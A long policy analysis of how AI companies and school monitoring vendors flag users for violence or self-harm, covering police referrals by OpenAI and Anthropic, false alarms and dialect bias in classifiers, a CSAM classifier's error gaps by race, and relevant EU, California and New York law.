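Since the attack, OpenAI has said more about how often it contacts the police. It reported over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Rijo points out, gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so there is no way to tell how much the new criteria increased the number. OpenAI also didn't say which countries' authorities it contacted, how many cases involved a threat to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest or charges.

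If ChatGPT has at least 800 million weekly users, 200 referrals in three months is at most one for every four million users. The referral threshold must still be high, or the systems that select cases for review must miss many.

OpenAI's transparency page lists 126,597 reports of child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the referrals. Much of the difference is probably because an illegal image is itself what has to be reported, whereas a violent message may be a plan, a joke or part of a story.

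The police seldom contact OpenAI first in an emergency. In the second half of 2025, they and other government agencies sent the company 10 emergency requests for user data, and it disclosed data in response to one, according to its report for that period. OpenAI received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. These requests may concern many kinds of emergency, but they are few compared with 200 referrals in a single quarter, so in most urgent cases the police probably learn about a conversation only if the provider decides to tell them.

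OpenAI says its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". According to Rijo, the company supported this with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer. The farmer's case shows that a referral can do both good and harm.

### The farmer in Espírito Santo

Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports for BBC News Brasil on a 36-year-old man from the state of Espírito Santo, whom she calls João. The police say that over about two months he told ChatGPT things that pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and take his own life. In one message he wrote that he had offered someone money to kill him and the boy, and that the person had refused because the boy was a child.

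OpenAI's safety system raised an alert, and the company told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The case reached the state police on 16 June 2026. They arrested the suspect three days later, the day before they expected him to act.

Terra's *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho* (2026) gives the police account from the week after the arrest. Officers said the man wanted to avoid paying child support, claimed to already have a gun and poison, and had talked about attacking schools, churches and public officials. The article doesn't say whether the police found any weapons. It also gives his age as 56, which is a reason to treat details from early reports with caution.

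A court released him on 13 August, after 54 days in detention, because the investigation had taken too long. The police had not finished it and prosecutors had not charged him. The court ordered him to wear an electronic ankle tag and to stay away from his son and the boy's mother. These restrictions suggest that the court still saw some danger, and his release doesn't show that he was innocent.

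His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is strong, because the replies can show whether a user brought up a subject himself or was answering a question, and whether he and the chatbot were making up a story together. A provider that thinks a conversation is serious enough to send to the police should send both sides, or at least keep both for the court.

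In one of the messages Diniz quotes, the man wrote that he wanted to know where his urge to kill people came from, and that he liked seeing others suffer. The police could reasonably read this as a confession of violent desires. A therapist might also see a person trying to understand something that frightened him. Both could be right. He was apparently suicidal as well, so his case doesn't fit well into separate policies for people who may hurt themselves and people who may hurt others.

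OpenAI used the story as an example of success before any trial had established whether the plan was real. If it was, the referral may have saved a child's life, and the man's 54 days in detention were a small harm by comparison. If not, he was held that long over things he had typed to a chatbot.

### Two referrals by Anthropic

Anthropic has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from news reports. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and also banned his account. The man told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him.

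About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot people at the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she had been using Claude as a diary.

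Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold, though he doesn't think it should have kept quiet in either case. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic waited more than three days, which is a long time if it believed the threat, although it said its process had worked as intended. That case is also unusual because the threat was to Anthropic's own staff. Almost any business would report such a threat, so the case reveals little about how Anthropic treats threats to strangers.

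As far as the reports show, neither referral depended on the user persisting for long. A few messages were enough because they were so explicit. The Brazilian conversations went on for two months, but in that case too the police stressed what the man had said he would do and when.

These cases are also poor evidence for a lower threshold. According to the police, the Brazilian farmer gave a target, a means and a date, so he would probably have met OpenAI's old standard. Both Claude users named a target and a weapon. The newer criteria are for people who reveal less, and no provider has described a case in which those criteria prevented an attack by such a person.

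### How low the threshold should be

The argument for referring more users to the police is that a missed attack can kill many people, while a mistaken referral may end with a short conversation at the door. The company may also be the only one who has seen the warning signs. Its reviewers see only the chats, but the police can check whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before. On this view, the company can refer a user based on a reasonable concern, without being sure.

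Civil libertarians can answer that the company doesn't control how police respond to a referral. Depending on the force, they may send a mental health worker or armed officers, and in some countries the police themselves are the main danger. Unlike a ban, which a user can appeal, a referral can't be taken back. People may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including those whose thoughts are unwanted and who have never hurt anyone.

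Much of the disagreement is over how harmful a mistaken referral to the police is. Suppose a society would accept 1,000 unnecessary police visits to prevent one killing. A referral would then be worthwhile if it had more than about a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a killing. But if a mistaken referral typically led to weeks in jail, the same society might accept only 20 mistakes for each killing prevented, and the chance would have to be about one in 20, or 50 times as high.

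The right threshold for reporting a user therefore depends on what the report is likely to lead to. A provider can justify a referral on fairly weak evidence if the police or a health service can offer a quiet visit from someone trained to assess threats, but it should require much stronger evidence if immediate arrest is likely. O'Leary's promise of direct contacts with the Canadian police could help, because reviewers who know how a police force works can better predict how it will respond.

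OpenAI faces dozens of legal claims for not reporting one user to the police, which gives it a strong incentive to report every doubtful case. Doing so would protect the company in court more than it would protect the public, because the police would have to find the few dangerous people among a much larger number of weak reports. A legal duty to warn could strengthen or limit this incentive, depending on how legislators write it.

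#### What the numbers would have to show

OpenAI's six-monthly Community Safety Report is supposed to include anonymised examples and supporting data. The company will naturally pick examples that went well, so they can't settle the argument. A record of what happened after every referral would be more useful: whether the police made contact, found a weapon or another sign of preparation, arrested anyone, or closed the case as unfounded. The report should also count detentions that ended without charges and injuries during police visits.

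The most informative group would be the people who, like Van Rootselaar, were banned by OpenAI for violence after a human review but not referred to the police. OpenAI hasn't said how many there were in 2025. If there were 100, one mass killer among them would suggest that the old threshold was badly wrong. If there were 100,000, referring them all would have sent police to an enormous number of harmless people for each attack prevented, and a better way of choosing whom to refer would matter more than a lower threshold.

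Because OpenAI assesses risk with structured criteria, researchers could also compare people who narrowly qualified for a referral with people who narrowly didn't. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a difference in later violence would be reasonable evidence that referrals help. Because attacks would be rare, detecting a difference would take a long time. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, or 800 a year. Even if 1% of the people referred would otherwise have attacked someone, referrals could prevent only about eight attacks a year, and fewer among the borderline cases.

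Researchers would therefore need to combine data from several companies and count less extreme outcomes, such as credible threats and weapons offences. They would also need the police to cooperate, since a company can't find out on its own whether someone it reported, or decided not to report, later hurt anyone. An independent body could match the records without giving the companies access to criminal files or the police access to millions of conversations.

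## School monitoring software: false alarms and unequal errors

School monitoring software scans pupils' writing for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying and violence. American schools have bought more of it every year since 2013, according to *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, a study of the companies that sell it. Such monitoring is the longest-running large-scale attempt to find young people at risk by flagging what they write. Schools can often check whether a flag was right, because staff can talk to the pupil. The monitoring has produced some evidence about false alarms, but very little about whether the alerts protect anyone or which pupils' writing the software most often misclassifies.

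Most of these pupils are writing to friends, doing homework or searching the web, not testing a chatbot's limits. A single sentence can trigger an alert.

### From a sentence to an alert

Companies such as Bark, Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly generally run their software in the background on school devices and accounts, according to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024). Bark's software monitors emails, documents, messages and web searches, including images and video, in English and Spanish, but not on devices that the school didn't provide. More than 5 million American children attended schools that used it, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021).

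A classifier flags worrying items. At Gaggle, employees then review them and alert the school to any that seem serious, by phone if the danger looks immediate. Some alerts also reach the police.

GoGuardian originally sold filters that blocked pornography. After a pupil died by suicide at a school that was testing its software, an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death, and the company began looking for signs of self-harm. Its first system matched keywords and sent thousands of irrelevant alerts, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). GoGuardian then added machine learning, which it said made the alerts more accurate. It now sells them under the name Beacon.

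In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, 88% of teachers said their school tracked pupils' online activity in some way. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the group, told The Pitch that schools can customise many of these tools to flag particular content or find a particular kind of pupil (*Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*). Two schools using the same product may therefore have very different false alarm rates.

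### False alarms in Lawrence, Kansas

Companies seldom publish how often their alerts are wrong, so the best figures come from schools that keep their own records. The Associated Press article *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which Gaggle had alerted to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

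The officials judged a little over a third of the alerts to be real. That precision is much higher than a classifier alone could reach when looking for something very rare. Gaggle's reviewers had presumably removed many of the false positives first, and an "issue" could be far less serious than a suicide plan. The officials may also have dismissed some pupils who were in danger, and the figures don't cover pupils in danger whom Gaggle never flagged.

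Some false alarms came from the subject of the work. Natasha Torkzaban, a former pupil, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Gaggle also reported suspected nudity in a photography class's pictures and deleted them from the pupils' online storage. Pupils who had kept copies could show Gaggle was wrong. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) gives a similar example, in which software can't tell research on the poet Sylvia Plath, who died by suicide, from a search by a suicidal pupil.

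Pupils who write fiction risk setting off false alarms, as do novelists who use chatbots. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of the district. It flagged about one in four at the district's arts school, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, Value the Markets' copy of an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. One pupil at the arts school had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. Creative work may explain much of the school's higher rate, but its pupils may also have written more on school accounts or been more distressed.

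### Jokes, arrests and involuntary examinations

In August 2023, classmates in a chat teased a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required her to have a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

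Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence to the police, so a company that sends an alert can't assume the recipient is free to respond gently.

In Florida, Snapchat's automated system detected a girl's joke about school shootings in a private post. The company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. This case resembles a referral by an AI company more than school monitoring does, because nobody at the school could interpret the joke first. At a school in West Palm Beach, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. According to a pupil who interviewed the teacher, staff or officers took the two away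 about five minutes later. Software that records deleted text can catch a real threat, but it can also lead to someone being punished for something they had decided not to send.

These cases show how badly a response can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Lurye gives no total for arrests, and schools have little reason to publicise a quiet conversation with a pupil who was joking.

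The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental health emergencies. That is about one for every seven alerts, whereas the 988 crisis line sent help against the caller's wishes in about one call in 120. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the Polk programme may have received only the most serious alerts and many 988 callers are in no immediate danger. Still, 988 counsellors have to look for a less invasive option before sending anyone, and a district that sends alerts to officers needs a similar rule.

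Some of the 72 examinations may have prevented a suicide. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the civil rights group Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. A child who has had one may also be less willing to tell an adult about suicidal thoughts in the future.

### Whether the alerts help

Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Chele Pierce, said an alert gives her a chance to meet a pupil she may not know and start building a relationship. On this view, even a false alarm can have some value, as long as it leads to a conversation with a counsellor.

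RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed parents, advocates and school staff about the software for a report released in December 2023 and republished as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). The researchers concluded that the tools could be a useful part of suicide prevention, but that schools needed better evidence on the risks and benefits. According to K-12 Dive, interviewees worried about sensitive data, weak oversight and the lack of research on accuracy. RAND recommended telling families about the monitoring and asking communities for their views.

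The Independent reported that when reporters asked the Vancouver school district for records, it inadvertently gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them. A false alarm can therefore harm a pupil even if the school immediately recognises the mistake, because it puts a private document in a file that others may see.

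The 2021 study of Bark's data found links between what pupils wrote or saw online and later suicide-related behaviour. This suggests the text contains useful information about risk. But the study can't show that an alert makes a pupil safer, because that depends on what the school does next.

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether Gaggle or Beacon reduces self-harm. Researchers could have districts introduce the software at randomly chosen times, then compare hospital visits for self-harm before and after each district started using it. They would need many districts, because serious self-harm is rare. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how many pupils in Lawrence would have got help anyway from a friend or teacher.

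*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot, Alongside, that handles flags more carefully. When the system detects a possible risk, the chatbot tells the pupil it is concerned and asks whether it understood correctly. If the pupil says no, a member of the company's clinical team checks the chat within 24 hours. If the pupil says yes, the chatbot asks what is happening. It then assesses severe cases, gives a crisis line number, helps write a safety plan and notifies the school.

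This is the direct question that crisis lines ask, with a human check to catch pupils who deny a real problem. It also gives the company a record of which flags were wrong. Gaggle can't do the same with an essay or a private message, because the pupil isn't talking to the software.

### Which pupils the software wrongly flags

TIME describes reports that monitoring software has disproportionately flagged LGBTQ pupils' searches, and cites a 2023 study that found such programs consistently flag content about race, gender and sexual orientation. An alert about a search on sexual orientation can reveal a pupil's sexuality to school staff, and possibly to parents, before the pupil has chosen to tell anyone. That harm occurs even if the school decides the pupil is in no danger.

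These reports don't establish a higher rate of false alarms. American LGBTQ teenagers report suicidal thoughts much more often than their classmates, so even an accurate system would flag more of them. To measure the error, researchers would have to compare how often the software flagged pupils in each group who were not at risk. Monitoring companies don't publish the data this requires, and as the TIME essay notes, outsiders can't easily audit a system when they don't know how it generates alerts.

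Poorer pupils may get more false alarms even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Education Week (2021) reported the concern that pupils without their own computer have to use the school's for everything, so the software monitors more of their private life. Classmates who have a laptop at home can search for the same things on it without being monitored.

The concern about Black pupils rests mainly on research into how classifiers treat dialect. There is even less evidence about disabled pupils and those writing in a second language. A pupil learning English might translate a harmless idiom literally into something that looks like a threat, and a pupil with depression might mention suicide in a message about their treatment. Software could plausibly flag either message by mistake, but without error rates nobody knows whether such mistakes are common.

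### Dialect and identity in language classifiers

The best-known measurement comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), in which Maarten Sap and colleagues examined collections of tweets that people had labelled as offensive or acceptable. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. The bias came partly from the people doing the labelling, who were significantly less likely to judge a tweet offensive when the researchers told them about its dialect.

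Those classifiers were much simpler than the language models companies use now, but later research has found related problems in newer systems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, including Sap, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training so that it learns to produce the kind people prefer. The researchers compared paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. On average, the reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and they frequently scored those texts lower.

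*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 spoke positively of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. A provider that tests its model by adding "I am Black" to a prompt could miss this problem. The paper also notes that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American English.

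OpenAI has acknowledged that identity terms could trigger false hate flags in its moderation tool, and has partly corrected the problem. It has also tested the tool in forty languages, but those tests don't measure the error rate for someone who writes imperfect English or mixes two languages in one message.

None of this research measured wrongful bans. Reward models aren't used to close accounts, and a provider may combine several classifiers with human review. But Anthropic's enforcement classifiers are versions of Claude, and other companies also use language models to judge users' messages. If a model treats a dialect as more hostile, a classifier built from it could do the same unless the company tests for and corrects this bias.

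### OpenAI's figures for its CSAM classifier

OpenAI has published error figures by group for one classifier, which looks for previously unknown child sexual abuse images. It released the classifier on 16 November 2026 with a model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it performs. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. ROOST, which makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the launch.

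*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing a Black child, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. These figures are based on the race of the children pictured, not of the people who uploaded the images, so they don't show who might wrongly lose an account.

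Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and want it to investigate the causes. They point out that other developers don't publish such figures, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than theirs. Publishing also exposes a company to criticism or even legal liability that more secretive competitors avoid. A buyer or regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every developer.

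OpenAI could catch more images of Black children by lowering the score at which the classifier flags an image, but this would probably also produce more false positives. Better training data could reduce both missed images and false positives. ROOST notes that the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children.

The OpenAI (2026) card has a separate section on precision in real use, which can be much lower than in tests because nearly all the images people upload are harmless.

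Results from real traffic vary. At fal, which runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new child sexual abuse material, according to Newsroom America. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The figures measure different things, since a confirmed violation may not lead to a ban, but both are good reasons to have a person review flags before anyone loses an account.

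OpenAI also estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool but find roughly as many abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse. That would be a substantial improvement for people who upload innocent pictures, but the estimate doesn't show what share of flags would still be false alarms. Precision could rise from 1% to 2%, in which case almost every flag would still be wrong, or from 40% to 80%, in which case one in five would be.

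### How a small gap grows

A small difference in false positive rates per message can produce a large difference in suspensions. Suppose each user in Groups A and B sends 1,000 harmless messages a year, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.10% of Group A's messages and 0.15% of Group B's, a difference of one message in 2,000. The table shows the share of each group that would reach a suspension threshold within the year if the errors were independent.

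| False flags needed for a suspension | Group A suspended | Group B suspended | Group B's risk compared with Group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 78% | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 8.0% | 19% | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.9% | about 5 times |

Waiting for more flags protects people in both groups, but a growing share of the remaining mistakes affects Group B. A threshold of five is still far better for Group B than a threshold of one. However, the provider can't assume that a rule with few mistakes treats people equally.

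Real errors are seldom independent, and an average can hide a small number of people who get most of the flags. Suppose the classifier treats 90% of Group B exactly like Group A, but wrongly flags 0.6% of the messages from the other 10%, who write in a dialect it handles badly. Group B's average is still 0.15%, but about 7.5% of the group would now reach five flags, roughly 20 times Group A's share.

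Heavier use has a similar effect. Someone in Group A who sent 2,000 messages would have about a 5% chance of reaching five flags, compared with 0.4% for someone who sent 1,000. So a pupil who does everything on a school computer could collect more alerts than a classmate with the same habits and a private laptop. Dividing flags by usage, as Microsoft's dashboard does, wouldn't correct for dialect, because the classifier makes more errors per message in some dialects.

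Given three abuse images of Black children, the CSAM classifier would miss all three about 5.8% of the time if its errors were independent, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% for the other groups. Misses on images of the same child would probably be correlated, so the true chance of missing all three could be much higher.

### What AI companies don't publish

The large AI companies don't publish false positive rates for account enforcement broken down by dialect, language or disability. They also don't publish how many flags people typically have when they lose an account, or how many people get repeated flags that reviewers later dismiss. Without the last two figures, outsiders can't estimate how much a gap between groups in the error rate per message grows by the time of a ban.

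Most of the available numbers are totals. Anthropic, for example, reported 859 images to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) between April 2024 and March 2025. It found them by matching known images, a method that seldom makes mistakes, so the count is little help in judging classifiers that have to interpret text. Other safety tools also lack error data. Tech Policy Press notes that a company choosing a CSAM classifier usually can't find out how its performance varies with gender or skin tone.

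Appeal outcomes are a poor substitute for measured error rates. People who struggle with written English may be more likely to be flagged by mistake and less likely to write a successful appeal. They could then have a low rate of overturned bans because the appeals process works badly for them. Providers already know each account's country and language, so they could at least publish the numbers of appeals and reversals for each.

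Providers usually don't know a user's race or disability, and asking everyone would create a new privacy risk. But they could test their classifiers with paired messages that have the same meaning in different dialects, or in fluent and imperfect English, as Mire and colleagues did with reward models. Volunteers, including people with disabilities that affect how they write, could supply realistic examples. Providers could then run a year of simulated messages through their actual rules and count the suspensions in each group, since a test of single messages would miss most of the difference between groups.

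## What the law requires

Laws that bear on repeated boundary-testing mostly regulate how a provider may suspend an account, when it must offer a crisis line, and when it must or may tell someone else. The EU's Digital Services Act includes the number of violations in its test for suspending a user. California and New York require certain chatbots to offer help after a single sign of suicidal thoughts. American courts have long held therapists responsible for protecting people whom their patients threaten, but it is unsettled whether AI companies have a similar duty.

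### The EU's rule on repeat misuse

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the platform must warn the user first and may suspend them only for a reasonable period. It must judge each case individually and consider at least:

- how many manifestly illegal items the user provided in a given period
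- what proportion of the user's content they made up
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the user intended, if the platform can tell.

Considering the proportion of a user's activity that is abusive keeps heavy users from being penalized just for their volume. Microsoft's dashboard does this by showing the share of requests that are abusive. A single grave post may still matter more than any count. The act doesn't define "frequently", but platforms must describe their policy in their terms, with examples of what they take into account and how long suspensions last.

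Most boundary-testing would not meet this test. Asking a chatbot five times for something it refuses is rarely illegal, and a jailbreak attempt usually breaks only the provider's own rules. The act lets companies enforce those rules, provided they do so proportionately.

### Reasons, complaints and threats to life

Other articles apply more widely, to any "hosting service", meaning one that stores information at a user's request. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends or closes an account over a user's content must give specific reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule or law involved, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. A warning isn't on the list of restrictions that require reasons, so the programmer who complained about OpenAI's unexplained cyber-abuse warning would have no claim under this article unless a suspension followed.

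Online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' content to the public, must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and they can't rely entirely on automated systems to decide complaints. Users can then go to a dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, though its decisions aren't binding.

Article 18 makes some referrals compulsory. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may be past, present or "likely to take place". This threshold is lower than OpenAI's voluntary standard of an imminent and credible risk, because the article requires only a suspicion and doesn't mention imminence. The article doesn't cover suicide, which is not a crime in EU countries. It is unclear whether a company "becomes aware" of a threat when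 a classifier flags it or only when a person reads it.

### Which chatbots the act covers

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) describes it as the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

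The designation doesn't bring private chats under Article 23, which applies to platforms and not to search engines. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts, and that its public custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users build and share, also meet the definition of a platform. Private chats don't meet that definition because ChatGPT doesn't show users' prompts to the public. Other scholars doubt that ChatGPT is a hosting service, since the model writes most of the text.

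If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, someone who publishes illegal custom GPTs gets the protections of Article 23, while someone OpenAI bans over private messages gets only a statement of reasons. OpenAI would also have to report suspected threats to life in private chats. In its European transparency report, OpenAI includes ordinary ChatGPT conversations and mentions complaints under Article 20 and suspensions under Article 23, but doesn't specify which services it thinks those articles cover.

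Grok is easier to classify when it answers in public on X, which is an online platform. But it isn't obvious that a user who asks Grok for an illegal image has "provided" the image Grok posts. Article 23 was written for people who upload things, and it fits awkwardly when the company's model generates the content at a user's request.

#### Error rates and outside researchers

The act also requires providers to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. OpenAI gave no error rate in its report for 2024, but it described how it trains and checks its human reviewers and reported a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test.

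The designation could eventually produce better evidence. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that approved researchers will be able to request data to study serious risks and test whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Researchers could ask how often repeated flags are wrong. OpenAI might object that such data concern the chat function and not search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled whether the chat function counts as a "related system" that the company must assess.

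### California's SB 243

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes simple voice assistants, most video game characters, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably qualifies, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not on how the company markets it.

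An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must publish details of it. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the protocol must include a message referring them to a crisis service. A single statement triggers this duty, and a user who repeats it must get the same referral each time. The law doesn't require a human to read the conversation, and it doesn't cover threats against other people.

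From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. A total of 100,000 referrals could mean 100,000 people who each saw one message, or 1,000 people who each saw 100. It would not reveal a case like that of Adam Raine, whom ChatGPT reportedly referred to help more than 100 times. The reports can't include personal information, but operators could publish how many users received one, several or dozens of referrals without identifying anyone.

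People harmed by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They would have to show that the operator broke the law, which is difficult if the operator displayed the required message but it didn't help.

### New York's companion law

New York's law took effect two months earlier, on 5 November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. As in California, a single expression of suicidal thoughts or self-harm is enough to trigger the referral.

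New York's definition of an AI companion is narrower than California's, covering only systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a conversation about personal matters. A general chatbot that remembers its users but seldom asks how they feel might not qualify. The California Broadband & Video Association has called California's definition too broad and recommended New York's instead, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The narrower definition would exempt many ordinary assistants, but people also confide in those, as Raine did.

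New York doesn't require annual reports on crisis referrals. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California's law relies on lawsuits by people who have been harmed.

Both laws cover one kind of persistence, time spent. New York requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* notes that California's law doesn't explain how operators should determine a user's age.

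### California's new duty to alert parents

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a law named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act. The law, which OpenAI supported, also limits how long minors can use chatbots.

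The year before, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from minors if the bots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after critics said the legislature should handle the issue. SB 1119 drew on that proposal.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill's 25 June version, which lawmakers later amended. That version gave operators until July 2027 to comply. If a child's account was linked to a parent's and showed a "substantial risk" of certain harms, the operator had to notify the parent within 12 hours. The operator also had to tell the child in advance that the parent could be notified. OpenAI has promised to send alerts within an hour, and 12 hours would be far too slow for a teenager who had already begun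 a suicide attempt.

The June version had two other weaknesses. It covered only harms caused by using the chatbot, so a teenager whose despair came from bullying at school might not have met the definition. It also required operators to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. That is good for privacy, but it would erase the months of history that made Raine's later messages so alarming. A safety summary like OpenAI's could preserve the warning if the law allowed an exception for it.

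The same version limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the settings. For someone whose use was as heavy as Raine's, the limit could have mattered more than another crisis message. It would also apply to every teenager, without relying on a classifier to identify who was at risk.

### The therapist's duty to protect

The main American precedent for requiring someone to respond to another person's threats is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

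In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The psychologist in the 1976 case had already called the police about his patient, so a referral alone doesn't necessarily satisfy the duty.

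People generally have no legal duty to control what others do. The California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It also protects therapists who make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and some permit a warning but don't require one.

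The *Tarasoff* duty doesn't extend to suicide in the same way. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents that she might kill herself. Therapists must still treat suicidal patients competently, but *Tarasoff* would be a weak basis for requiring a chatbot company to call a user's family.

#### Whether it should apply to AI companies

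The best argument for extending the duty to AI companies is that once a trained reviewer has read a user's plan to kill a named person, that person needs a warning as much as if the user had told a therapist. The company also has some control over the user because it can restrict access. The duty doesn't always require a clinical relationship, since in 2018 the California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. But an AI company, unlike a university, usually has no relationship with the potential victim.

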